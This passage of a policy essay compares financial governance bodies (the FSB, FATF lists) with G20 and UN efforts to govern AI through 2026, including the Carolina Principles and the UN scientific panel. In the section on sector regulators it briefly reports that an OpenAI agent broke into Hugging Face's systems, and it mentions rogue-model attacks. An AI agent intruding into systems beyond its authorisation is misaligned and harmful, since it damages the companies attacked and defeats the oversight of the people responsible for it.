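In 2025 South Africa's G20 presidency asked the Board to review how it monitors reforms, because members feared that commitment to them was weakening. FSB (2025) announced that Randal Quarles, a former American central banker who had once chaired the Board, would lead the work. His interim report found that countries had most fully adopted the reforms agreed soon after the 2008 financial crisis, and had adopted later ones less evenly. It suggested that the memory of the crisis had spurred the early work, and that the COVID-19 pandemic had then diverted regulators' attention.

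The last parts of the Basel III rules on bank capital, published in 2017, were due to take effect in January 2023. Britain postponed them to 2027. The United States proposed rules in 2023, met strong opposition, and had no new timetable when the interim report appeared in October 2025. By then Basel III was on course to take nearly 20 years from conception to full adoption. In March 2026 the FSB (2026) said it would look for the causes of the slowdown in the next phase of the review.

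Rules on crypto-assets have lagged further. In July 2023 the Board published one set of recommendations on crypto-asset businesses and another on stablecoins, which are tokens an issuer promises to redeem at a fixed value, usually a dollar. In a survey six months later, 62% of members expected to be in line with the crypto-asset recommendations by 2025, and 60% with the stablecoin recommendations.

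A peer review that the FSB (2025) published in October 2025 checked their progress. Officials from Hong Kong, France, India, Japan and elsewhere sorted each jurisdiction into one of five stages, from no framework to final rules. The results, as of August 2025, look like this when the Board's own members are separated from the volunteers who also took part:

| | Board members assessed | With final rules | Volunteers with final rules |
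|---|---|---|---|
| **Crypto-asset businesses** | 18 | 6 (EU, Hong Kong, Indonesia, Japan, Singapore, Türkiye) | 5 |
| **Stablecoins** | 19 | 3 (EU, Hong Kong, Japan) | 2 |

A third of the members had final rules for crypto businesses and about a sixth had them for stablecoins, well below what the survey had suggested. Even final rules often fell short of the recommendations. The table lists the United States only under stablecoins, where it had proposed rules but not finalized them. India, whose finance ministry supplied one of the reviewers, had no framework for either. China and Saudi Arabia are also listed as having no framework, because they prohibit crypto-asset activities.

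Crypto has not yet caused a general financial crisis, so governments have had less reason to hurry, and they disagree about whether to welcome the industry or ban it. Both are also true of AI. The peer review warns that uneven rules let companies choose lenient countries, but a country that stays behind faces no penalty except being named in the table.

### The cost of a place on the FATF's lists

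The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism, publishes a list that hurts the countries named on it. In most respects it resembles the Board. The G7 founded it in 1989, it has no founding treaty, its secretariat is at the OECD in Paris, and its roughly 40 members decide by consensus. Regional partner bodies extend its 40 recommendations to more than 200 jurisdictions.

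Officials from other countries assess each jurisdiction's laws and how well they work in practice. A country with poor results usually gets a year to improve. If serious weaknesses remain, FATF members place it on the "grey list" and agree a plan with deadlines. Inspectors visit the country before the members remove it from the list. The worst cases go on a "black list". These include North Korea and Iran, against which the FATF calls for countermeasures. At Pittsburgh, G20 leaders asked the FATF to publish a list of high-risk countries by February 2010.

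The FATF cannot fine anyone. Listing hurts a country because banks abroad ask customers there more questions, take longer to process their payments or stop serving them. Banks do this because their own regulators can punish them for handling dirty money.

Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated the effect of grey-listing on capital flows in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper, using data on 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. Because investors may avoid a badly governed country whether or not it is listed, they used a machine-learning method to select which of many other possible explanations for capital flows to hold constant. They found that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP when a country was on the grey list, which would be $3.8 billion for an economy of $50 billion.

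The estimate is surprisingly large, since many developing countries receive less foreign direct investment than that in a normal year. The method can only adjust for measured factors, so an unmeasured one, such as a corruption scandal that frightened investors and also led to the listing, could account for part of the fall. A 2016 study by Matthew Collin and colleagues for the Center for Global Development, an American think tank, used records of payments between banks and found a smaller effect. Grey-listed countries received up to 10% fewer payments from abroad, while the number they sent did not change. The two figures measure different things, but both suggest that listing has an economic cost.

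The list has included fairly large economies. Türkiye was on it from 2021 to 2024 and South Africa from 2023 to 2025, and both changed their laws to get off it. The largest economies have faced less risk of being listed. In 2016 evaluators gave the United States the lowest grade for its rules on identifying the owners of companies, but its overall results kept it off the list.

It is less clear whether the lists reduce crime. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized less than 1% of the criminal money passing through the financial system. The FATF can therefore show considerable compliance but little measured effect on crime, and some of the burden falls on people who have done nothing wrong, such as families waiting for money from relatives abroad.

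An AI list would need someone to act on it, as banks do with the FATF's list. Under the jurisdictional certification designed by Trager and colleagues, governments would have to do this by banning imports. The FATF's method requires less of governments because private firms react on their own. Insurers, investors in data centres and large corporate customers might do the same for AI, but only if they expected to be liable for dealing with a badly regulated developer.

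### What finance had in 2009

Finance is the best evidence so far for Manning's claim that governments agree after a catastrophe. The 2008 crisis hit most G20 members within months, and all of them had seen how one country's bank could damage the others. Hiroshima and the anthrax letters had not produced agreement. One difference is that the financial crisis left no major power with an advantage it wanted to keep, whereas in 1946 the United States had the bomb and the Soviet Union wanted one. A serious AI accident might resemble either case, depending on whether the leading countries still thought they could win by developing AI faster.

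The Board could also draw on expertise outside the industry. Central banks employ thousands of economists, have their own income and can examine the banks they supervise. By contrast, few governments can examine a frontier AI model without the developer's help.

Banks were already licensed before 2008, so a regulator could order a bank to raise more capital and, in extreme cases, close it. This made new standards enforceable as soon as a country adopted them. Each year since 2011, for example, the Board has named 29 or 30 banks whose failure would endanger the whole system, and regulators make them hold more capital than other banks. An AI commission could publish a similar list of frontier developers, but in most countries no official would have the authority to require anything of them.

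John Schindler, the Board's secretary general, gives a further reason in the FSB's *Multilateralism, Utopia and the Financial Stability Board* (2026). Money moves quickly to wherever the rules are weakest, so a country with strict rules still suffers from a neighbour's lax ones, and each regulator gains if the others keep their rules strict too. Schindler concedes that the consensus among members has changed, and he has an interest in presenting the Board as healthy. But members still volunteer for work. In 2026, 29 jurisdictions agreed to write plans to make cross-border payments cheaper and faster.

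The argument applies only partly to AI. A model released in a country with weak rules can harm people everywhere, so other countries have a stake in those rules. But a government that expects to lead in AI may think it gains more from its own developers' speed than it loses from the shared risk.

### Proposals to copy the Board for AI

Proposals to copy the Financial Stability Board for digital technology are older than the present generation of AI models. In 2019 Robert Fay of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, proposed a Digital Stability Board to coordinate standards for data, AI and online platforms. The best-known proposal came in August 2023 from Ian Bremmer, founder of the political risk firm Eurasia Group, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who was by then running another AI company. In *The AI Power Paradox* (2023), they asked whether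 states could learn to govern AI before it was too late.

Their model was "macroprudential" regulation, which is meant to protect the financial system as a whole as well as individual banks. Eurasia Group says the AI equivalent, "technoprudential" governance, would identify threats to global stability early and limit them without stifling innovation.

Eurasia Group's *3 Governance Regimes for AI* (2023) proposes three institutions. A scientific panel under the UN would assess the technology. The United States, China and their largest technology companies would set up a monitoring and verification regime, like those of Cold War arms control, to stop dangerous systems from spreading. The Geotechnology Stability Board would sit between the two, as a body of technical experts supported by national regulators and standard setters. It would look for weaknesses that could turn a fast change in AI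 into a geopolitical crisis, and coordinate the response if a crisis occurred.

Bremmer's main argument is that rivals already work together in this way. GZERO Media's *Can the world learn how to govern artificial intelligence* argues that the United States, China and Europe cooperate in the Board and the BIS, despite many disagreements, because global finance is too important to let it break. Russia's absence since it invaded Ukraine shows the limits of this cooperation, but China has kept taking part through years of trade disputes with the United States.

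The comparison is weakest on the role of companies. Eurasia Group wants its board to work closely with large technology firms because it thinks they matter to geopolitical stability in the way the biggest banks matter to financial stability. But the biggest banks have no seat on the Financial Stability Board. Its members supervise those banks, which attend by invitation. Treating AI developers as partners from the start would give them an influence that regulators have tried to deny to banks. Suleyman ran one of those developers when he made the proposal.

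A copy of the board for AI would also lack most of the regulators that the original depends on. In the invented dispute over Norland's grid software, the new board could ask every member whether its law makes developers hand over their records after an accident, and publish a table with Norland at the bottom. Norland might change its law out of embarrassment, or it might stay at the bottom for years, as several of the original board's members have on crypto. If Norland had no AI regulator, nobody there would be responsible for catching up with the other members.

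"Stability" is also harder to define for AI. Bank regulators can disagree about how much capital is enough, but they all want to prevent bank failures from spreading. Even *Building Blocks for AI Governance* (Bremmer and Suleyman, 2023) accepts that AI governance is "not just one problem" and has no single overriding aim comparable to cutting greenhouse gas emissions. A board could start with a narrower goal on which most governments agree, such as preventing AI-assisted attacks on banks and power grids, but its members would quickly divide over disinformation or military AI.

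Petrou (2024), in *Why the World Needs a Financial Stability Board*, reported that two of the Republicans competing to lead the US House financial services committee were hostile to the existing Board. She argued that the world needs such a body, though not in its present form. The United States has remained a member, but a new board for AI seeking political support in Washington would lack the years of habit that help to protect the existing one.

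The Financial Stability Board has taken up part of the work itself. In April 2026 it was gathering information from members on whether Anthropic's Mythos model could help carry out cyberattacks on banks, Claims Journal (2026) reported. In August its chair, Andrew Bailey, who is also governor of the Bank of England, wrote to the G20's finance ministers about frontier AI. He called on authorities to support the safe release of new models and on banks to make sure they could recover from an attack, according to the FSB's summary of the letter (FSB, 2026). Bailey warned that many jurisdictions lack effective procedures for managing how companies develop and release such models, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability*. He wrote to the ministers again before their October meeting in Bangkok (Bailey, 2026, *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers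 and Central Bank Governors*).

Using the Financial Stability Board would be cheaper for the G20 than creating a new board, at least for risks to finance. It already has staff, money and direct access to ministers, and it reacted to Mythos sooner than other bodies would have. Its members supervise banks, so they can order a bank to prepare for an AI-assisted attack, but most of them have no authority to make a developer test a model or delay its release.

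## What the G20 has agreed on AI, 2019 to 2026

G20 leaders have discussed AI at most of their summits since 2018. They have adopted one set of principles, repeated them in a series of declarations, and run one task force that lasted a year. They have not created a body for AI comparable to the Financial Stability Board, which they set up within seven months of the collapse of Lehman Brothers. In 2026 the United States, as host, asked the other members not to set up new organisations to oversee AI.

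### The Osaka principles of 2019

G20 trade and digital economy ministers met in Tsukuba, Japan, on 8 and 9 June 2019, and their G20 statement (2019) introduced the G20 AI Principles. Leaders endorsed them in Osaka three weeks later. The wording came from a recommendation that the OECD had adopted in May. Five principles apply to those who develop or operate AI systems:

- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
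- human-centred values and fairness
- transparency and explainability
- robustness, security and safety
- accountability

The ministers attached guidance for governments on matters such as research, skills and international cooperation. All of it is non-binding and most is general. Under the transparency principle, for example, people harmed by an AI system's decision should be able to understand and challenge it, but the principle does not specify which records a developer must hand over or how quickly.

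The guidance encourages governments to gather evidence of their own progress, but it gives nobody the job of collecting, comparing or publishing that evidence. The OECD had told one of its committees to monitor how countries carried out its AI recommendation and to report within five years. The G20 copied the principles without that instruction. The omission mattered most for members outside the OECD, such as China and India.

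Later presidencies collected examples instead. At the Riyadh summit in 2020, the year of the two proposals for a standing body, leaders acknowledged a compilation of national AI policies, and in Rome in 2021 they welcomed another on small businesses (Raina and Batra, 2024, *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Interim Compliance Report*). Governments can learn from such examples but cannot tell from them which members have done nothing.

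The hosts also kept adding subjects. Turobov found AI in G20 documents on finance, education, labour rights, tourism and the fight against corruption. He sees this focus on separate fields as a strength, because AI poses different problems in farming than in health care. He also notes that the documents contain little about who owns AI systems, who profits from them and how much market power their makers have.

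### New Delhi and the idea of a climate-style panel

By the New Delhi summit in September 2023, ChatGPT had made AI a topic for heads of government. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for a G20 framework for "human-centric" AI governance. TechCentral reported that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, suggested a body similar to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). She said even AI's makers were asking political leaders to regulate it.

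The IPCC assesses research and does not regulate, so the G20 could have set up a similar body for AI by declaration. A week later Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, welcomed the idea of a scientific panel, provided that experts from the developing world took part. But the New Delhi declaration did not include one. In the declaration, the leaders agreed to pursue a "pro-innovation regulatory/governance approach" and to "promote international cooperation and further discussions on international governance for AI". The United Nations later created a scientific panel on AI.

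### How a promise to keep talking scored 100%

That last promise was one of nine from New Delhi that the G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto chose to score. Its analysts gave a member +1 if it had promoted both international cooperation and discussion of international governance, 0 if it had promoted only cooperation, and −1 if it had done neither.

In the interim report, which covers the period to May 2024, 18 members received +1, and Argentina and Mexico received 0:

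**average score = (18 × 1 + 2 × 0) ÷ 20 = +0.90**

The group then converts the scale, which runs from −1 to +1, into a percentage:

**percentage = (0.90 + 1) ÷ 2 = 95%**

Eighteen of the 20 members graded, or 90%, complied fully. The overall figure is higher, at 95%, because partial compliance, scored as 0, counts half as much as full compliance. A group would score 50% if every member complied partially, or if ten complied fully and ten did nothing. The analysts graded the 19 countries and the EU, but not the African Union, which joined the G20 at the New Delhi summit.

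*2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (Raina and Batra, 2024) extended the period to October 2024 and gave all 20 members +1, for an average of +1.00, or 100%. In the interim report, for example, the analysts had credited Argentina with supporting a UN resolution on AI and organising events such as a seminar on web accessibility, but had found no strong action on international governance. They raised its score in the final report, crediting it with supporting two UN resolutions and helping to draft the Council of Europe's convention on AI.

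The UN General Assembly adopted both resolutions by consensus, so nearly every country could have claimed the same credit. Costa Rica, Israel, Peru and Uruguay also took part in adopting the convention, although none of them had made the New Delhi promise. The analysts gave Australia and Brazil credit for attending Britain's AI summit in November 2023, which Britain had announced before the leaders met in New Delhi. They also listed later G20 declarations as evidence, so members could get credit for repeating the promise.

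Raina and Batra openly applied rules that count a verbal affirmation as action and do not require an initiative to be new. Those rules fit the promise, because leaders promised only to promote discussion, which they can do by talking. The perfect score is good evidence that no member had withdrawn from international talks on AI by late 2024, but not that the G20 changed how any government, company or AI model behaved.

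The score was also a poor predictor of what members would do next. The United States was among the 20 that scored +1, but in February 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, told an AI summit in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI." New India Abroad's *U.S. 'totally' rejects global AI governance* reports his reasoning that AI cannot lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control". The American government had changed by then, and a G20 promise does not bind later governments.

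### Rio and the South African task force

Brazil turned the discussion towards work and disinformation during its 2024 presidency. In July, labour ministers said they would establish guidelines on AI in the workplace, focused on preventing discrimination. In September, digital ministers met in Maceió and stressed that online platforms should be transparent, according to AP's *G20 nations agree to join efforts to fight disinformation*. At the Rio summit in November, leaders pledged to "leverage AI for good and for all".

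The G20 leaders created no body for AI, but they launched a Global Alliance against Hunger and Poverty, with a small secretariat at the UN's food agency. Brazil had made the alliance the centre of its presidency and helped to pay for it. The G20's informality therefore does not explain why it created no AI body that year. No host had yet given an AI body the same priority.

South Africa came closest in 2025, when it set up a task force on AI, data governance and innovation. The task force's meeting in Cape Town on 30 September produced only a chair's statement. The G20's *AI Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Data Governance and Innovation* (2025) mostly lists what "the meeting" noted, recognised or encouraged. The participants acknowledged the need for global cooperation and affirmed in the same sentence that each jurisdiction has the right to regulate AI itself.

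Two practical projects came out of the year. The AI for Africa Initiative, which the African Union developed with South Africa, is a voluntary platform meant to improve access to computing power, training and data on the continent. UNESCO set up a Technology Policy Assistance Facility to help governments write AI policies. Both are based outside the G20, so they could continue after South Africa's presidency ended. The chair's statement includes no funding figure for either and relies on voluntary contributions to develop AI in Africa.

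The Johannesburg declaration followed in November. South African officials said Washington had pressed them not to adopt one in its absence (Sasipornkarn, 2025, *G20 adopts declaration despite US boycott*). The leaders who attended linked AI to economic development and endorsed UNESCO's approach to AI ethics. A commentary for the Atlantic Council called this a diplomatic triumph for the Global South. It warned that norms are "sticky" once governments set them, and that the United States could end up following rules written by others.

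Events in 2026 have not borne out the warning so far. Within ten months, ministers from many of the same governments had accepted a text drafted by the United States. They acknowledged the G20's earlier work on AI and mentioned the 2019 principles by name, but not the Johannesburg declaration, the task force or the AI for Africa Initiative. A new G20 host can drop the previous year's priorities without repealing anything.

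### The American request at Chapel Hill

The United States narrowed the G20's agenda when it took over the presidency. Two anonymous delegates told the South China Morning Post in June that American negotiators wanted to remove language on poverty reduction, energy transition and gender from the leaders' declaration (Patrick, 2026, *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*). AI stayed on the agenda, and the Commerce Department and the White House technology office hosted a meeting on innovation in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September.

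Before it opened, a White House official told Reuters that the United States would press members "not to set up new regulatory organizations to oversee AI development". Rozen's report of the remark did not specify whether the official meant national regulators, international ones or both. Stan (2026) interpreted it broadly in *The Next Web* article *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, writing that Washington was asking others not to establish any bodies that could write rules, rather than proposing rules it preferred.

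Stan described Canada as pushing in the opposite direction from the United States. The evidence is one comment by a government spokesperson, who said the Canadian delegation would urge countries to balance innovation with "public trust and safety". That emphasis differs from the American one, but it is not a call for a new regulator or an international commission, and no member appears to have proposed either at Chapel Hill.

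Executives played a prominent part in the meeting. Elon Musk of SpaceX told ministers by video that new things should be "default legal" and complained that the EU generally did the opposite. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued against restrictions on open-weight models, which anyone can download. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called on the G20 to set up safety tests for AI systems, according to Insurance Journal's *US Urges Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation at G20 Tech Meeting* (2026). Ministers did not take up his suggestion.

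### What the ministers agreed

The ministers issued two texts on 2 September. The first, the G20's ministerial statement (2026), has six parts, or "pillars":

1. Policies that promote innovation.
2. The use of AI in public services.
3. Training for workers, including a voluntary AI Prosperity Compact with companies and universities.
4. Intellectual property, where each country's own legal process will settle how copyright applies to AI.
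5. Technical standards, and the use of AI to compare them between countries.
6. Supply chains.

The other text, the G20's *Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), lists 24 aims that follow a technology from research to general use. Governments aim to fund basic research, simplify grant applications, and offer "regulatory sandboxes", which let a company test a product under supervision while exempt from some rules. They also aim to consider what people lose when a useful technology arrives late. The principles never mention AI by name, because they are meant to apply to any new technology.

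Neither text contains the American request. The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026), a Bloomberg report, says the principles urge countries to avoid creating new regulatory bodies, and TechRepublic gave a similar account. The relevant aims are milder than that, with members aiming to apply existing sector rules "where appropriate" and to write new rules for gaps that existing law cannot adequately cover. A government that decided its existing agencies could not supervise frontier models could create a new one and still comply with the principles.

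The wording also changed slightly during the talks or shortly before them. In Kratsios's prepared remarks, seen by Reuters, countries would agree to "reserve new regulation for novel considerations" (Rozen, 2026). In the final version, they aim to "focus any new regulation" on such considerations, which leaves room for new regulation on other matters. Every aim follows the words "We aim to", so members promised only to try.

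A sentence on sovereignty matters more for an international commission. In both texts the ministers want each member to make its own policies and "preserve national sovereignty" over emerging technologies, though members may still take part in talks with other countries. This does not forbid a joint body, but a government that opposed one could quote it. Governments in favour would find little support in the rest of the text beyond references to voluntary cooperation.

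Safety is less prominent than it was in 2019, when it was part of one of the five principles. The word appears once in the ministerial statement, in a passage on comparing test data between trading partners, and not at all in the Carolina Principles. Ministers preferred "secure" and "trustworthy". They affirmed that "consumers will determine which AI models best meet their needs". Consumer choice is a reasonable way to decide between two writing assistants, but it does not protect people harmed by a model that someone else chose to use.

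Neither text provides for monitoring, a follow-up report or a deadline. The Toronto analysts could score members on the Carolina Principles, and members would probably do well, since most governments already fund basic research and apply existing laws to new products.

Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, said that all G20 nations had endorsed the principles. But the texts are in the name of "Ministers of the G20 who assembled in Chapel Hill", and South Africa, which had run the AI task force a year earlier, was not invited to the 2026 meetings. Agreement among those who attended was still an achievement, because China refused in the same week to accept parts of the finance ministers' statement (MLex, *G20 members agree to innovation statement, split with China on global trade*, 2026). China may have found the innovation text easy to accept because the passage on sovereignty protects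 Chinese policy as much as American policy.

### The case for relying on existing regulators

The American case is that existing regulators already have legal powers and can judge AI products in their own fields better than a new agency that would have to learn about every field at once. A medicines agency knows how to test a product for hospitals, and an electricity regulator knows how grids fail. Kratsios told the ministers that they "should not treat every emerging technology as a first-of-its-kind policy problem". The Financial Stability Board's work on Anthropic's Mythos model supports this view, because the Board's members already supervised the banks at risk and could begin immediately.

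David Sacks, an outside adviser to President Trump, added that "a thicket of laws" already applies to AI. If a bank's software rejects loan applicants because of their race, discrimination law covers it whether or not the software uses AI. A second regulator with overlapping duties could give the bank conflicting orders.

Delay also does harm, which regulators tend to neglect because nobody can identify the people a late product would have helped. If a diagnostic tool would save 1,000 lives a year and a new agency took six months to review it, 500 people would die whom the tool would have saved. If the review had a 10% chance of finding a fault that would otherwise kill 2,000 people, it would save 200 lives on average and so do more harm than good.

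The same calculation can support the opposite conclusion. If the possible fault would kill 20,000 people, the review saves 2,000 lives on average and is well worth the wait. The conclusion depends on the size and probability of the harm, and for frontier models nobody knows either with much confidence. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, advised governments to "regulate practical and actual harm, and not regulate theoretical and hypothetical harm". This amounts to treating the probability of any harm that has not yet happened as zero. That approach works for faults that show up early and on a small scale, but not if the first accident is a catastrophe.

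Kratsios's position is less extreme than Huang's or Musk's. He has said that complete deregulation would not earn the public trust AI needs, according to Fox News, and that he wants rules for each sector, suited to each country's priorities.

### The case against

The same frontier model may write software for a bank, answer patients' questions and control an agent that acts on its own, so it does not belong to any one sector. Shortly before the Chapel Hill meeting, an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bank, hospital and airline regulators had no reason to supervise the agent beforehand. TechRepublic objected that the agreement shifts the burden to existing agencies that are ill-equipped for autonomous systems. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, said after the meeting that attacks by rogue models would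 require governments to coordinate closely.

Sector regulators also have trouble with foreign developers. After the hypothetical blackout, Sudova's electricity regulator could order its own grid operator to use different software, but it could not make the company in Norland hand over its logs. The Carolina Principles leave such matters to voluntary cooperation, which had already failed in that case.

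Commercial interest is another reason for caution about the argument for existing regulators, though it does not make the argument wrong. Several of the people who made it at Chapel Hill would profit if other governments accepted it. Nearly all of the largest AI companies are American, and Reuters noted that they want either to be regulated less or to help write the regulations.

The United States has not followed its own advice consistently. Its officials may examine some advanced models for up to 30 days before release under a voluntary framework, which it does not plan to publish. Sam Altman said that the government had reviewed OpenAI's Astra model and that the process was voluntary, adding, "But we of course did it." Axios' *EU tech chief* (2026) reports this and also quotes Virkkunen's view that Europe and the United States often end up with very similar safeguards by different routes.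 In June the United States used export controls to temporarily stop foreigners, including European allies, from using two of Anthropic's models.

Axios' *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was also debating a new regulatory body for AI, modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that oversees American brokers. Sacks opposed the idea and the administration had not decided. A defender of the American position could argue that existing departments carried out all of the measures above, but the new body would be the kind of organisation the administration had asked others to avoid.

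The US government can ask for early access to a frontier model because most of the leading developers are American and depend on its goodwill. Other countries, such as Indonesia or Argentina, could ask for the same access and receive nothing. An approach based on national sovereignty gives these countries authority over models they cannot examine, so they would gain most from an international body that shared test results.

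The American argument is therefore convincing for AI products used in an established industry, but much weaker for frontier models before release. It also applies less to a G20 AI commission that only collected and published information, because such a body would not duplicate the work of a medicines agency or a bank supervisor. The objection to that kind of commission is the one Kratsios made in New Delhi, that international governance of AI is undesirable in itself. The ministers at Chapel Hill did not endorse that objection.

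### What is known about the Miami summit

Leaders are due to meet on 14 and 15 December 2026 at President Trump's golf club in Doral, near Miami. According to The Star, the United States will ask them to formally adopt the Carolina Principles. Their approval would give the principles more political weight but no legal force. Stan argues that even non-binding G20 language matters, because national governments cite it when they act at home. A ministry that opposed a new AI regulator could point to a text its own head of government had approved.

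Trade is the main obstacle to a joint declaration. Marat Berdyev, the Russian foreign ministry's ambassador for the G20, said in early December that the draft was at an advanced stage but that disagreements remained, particularly on trade. RIA Novosti, citing the newspaper *Izvestia*, reported that the United States wanted the text to legitimise some of its trade restrictions. Berdyev mentioned no dispute over AI, but leaders normally adopt a declaration as a whole, so the disagreement over trade could also hold up the passages on AI. The ministers' September agreement would stand even if the leaders adopted no declaration.

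Some leaders have signalled that they want more than the Carolina Principles. *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026), a collection of articles that Global Governance Media published before the meeting, includes "We need just, equitable artificial intelligence governance" by China's president, Xi Jinping, and an article by Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, on AI, climate and the G20's agenda for 2027. Britain takes over the presidency after Miami. If its government wanted a standing AI body, it could put one on the 2027 agenda, but the United States could still block it.

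## The AI bodies that exist in 2026

The G20 has no standing body for AI, but governments have created or proposed several elsewhere. Manning proposed that a G20 commission define core principles and monitor a regulatory regime. Governments have already defined such principles several times. Their monitoring has so far been limited to questionnaires and voluntary tests, and no international AI body can inspect a company or government that refuses.

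### The UN's scientific panel

UN members decided in September 2024 to create a scientific panel on AI and agreed its terms in August 2025. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) provides for 40 experts who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They publish one report a year on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and can add shorter briefs. The reports summarise existing research and do not prescribe policy. The panel cannot take up Manning's principle on autonomous weapons because its remit excludes military AI.

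More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the UN's scientific panel on AI. The Secretary-General chose 40 of them, with no more than two from any country or employer. The list included two Americans, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*, but the US government demanded a recorded vote on the appointments. It called the panel and the accompanying dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports 117 votes in favour, two against (the United States and Paraguay) and two abstentions, so 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote. The General Assembly decides by majority, so the American objection did not delay the appointments, whereas in the G20 it would normally have stopped them.

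The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met on 3 March 2026. Its elected co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Its *Preliminary Report*, published on 1 July, warns that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. It also describes a dilemma for governments, which need evidence before they act but may not have clear evidence until it is too late.

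The General Assembly gave the panel no budget of its own. It asked the Secretary-General to find support "within existing resources" and encouraged donations. The donors named in the report are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund with money from the technology industry. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, complain that the report omits the amounts and conditions of the donations. The UN's office for digital technologies coordinates the secretariat, with help from the ITU and UNESCO.

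The General Assembly may decide in a 2027 review whether the panel continues. No country has a veto there, so the United States could not close the panel alone, whereas Russia used its Security Council veto to close the UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea.

The panel does neither of the commission's tasks. According to the United Nations, it will not "set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy". Its reports could help a monitoring body decide what to look for, but the resolution gives the panel no right to demand information from developers. Tucker and colleagues point out that the preliminary report warns that developers do many of the safety assessments of their own systems, yet relies heavily on developers' evidence for its claims about what AI can do. Oweke adds in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that four of the 40 members work mainly for large American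 technology companies.

### How the panel differs from the IPCC

The panel is the closest existing match for the IPCC-style body that Ursula von der Leyen suggested to the G20 in 2023, but its designers gave governments a much smaller role than they have in the IPCC.

Governments and observer organisations nominate the IPCC's authors, and scientists elected by the governments choose among the nominees. They chose more than 600 for the current assessment, who divide the work by chapter. Anyone could apply to join the UN's AI panel, whose 40 members cover fields from computer science to child safety. Oweke, who negotiated at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, reports that it wanted governments to have more say in nominations. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence.

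The IPCC also has an unusual method of approval, in which representatives of 195 governments must agree on every line of its summary for policymakers. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, credit this with getting the findings into national and international policy, presumably because a government finds it harder to dismiss a sentence it has approved. They also report the complaint that the IPCC has made overly optimistic predictions for the sake of political compromise. The AI panel's members settle their text themselves, without approval from governments or the UN, and according to the preliminary report, none of them endorses every point.

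An IPCC assessment typically takes five to seven years. A six-year assessment begun when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 would be finished in November 2028. The AI panel finished its preliminary report in three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), and will report every year. The IPCC uses its extra time for several rounds of review by outside experts and governments. The AI panel also had to write its own rules of procedure, because governments could not agree on detailed ones.

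Pouget and colleagues had advised against this combination. They feared that a purely scientific report from the UN would include less about risk and still not win governments' support. They wanted the UN to produce a slow, broad report that governments would help to write, and independent scientists elsewhere to produce a fast one each year on the risks of advanced AI. The fast report already had a model in one that Britain commissioned in November 2023, also led by Bengio. Its interim version took six months.

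The preliminary report has not played down risk. Tucker and colleagues have the opposite complaint, that it puts frontier AI and catastrophe first and gives less attention to harm from existing systems. Lack of government support is a bigger problem, since the United States, which has the most advanced developers, voted against the panel. But giving governments a larger role might not have prevented this. American officials helped approve IPCC summaries for more than 30 years, yet the United States announced in January 2026 that it was leaving the IPCC.

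### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The resolution that established the panel also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of up to two days for governments, companies, researchers and campaigners. It was launched at an event in New York in September 2025 and held its first full session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* counts more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) puts attendance at more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 countries.

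The session's main product was an 18-page summary by its co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia. It calls for more investment in computing power, data and skills in developing countries, and for the protection of human rights and children. Governments did not negotiate the text, so it does not bind them.

The blog EJIL: Talk! compared the statements that governments submitted. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI to be "grounded in international human rights law". The statements from Japan, Türkiye and a large bloc of developing countries that includes China did not mention human rights. The omission is weak evidence of opposition, because Japan has signed a treaty on AI and human rights. The recurring theme was access to the technology, and the blog suggested that governments might make commitments on it.

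The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked for more than most governments did. According to a UN transcript, a co-chair of one session recalled that he stressed common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to verify them. The Dialogue can discuss such methods but cannot adopt or apply them.

The next session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, will be harder because its co-chairs must consult governments and try to agree on "common understandings on priority areas". The Internet Governance Forum never had a task like this. The process could produce a set of principles, but agreement will be difficult with so many countries taking part. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) describes openness to every country as both the source of the Dialogue's legitimacy and its greatest challenge.

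### The OECD and its questionnaire for companies

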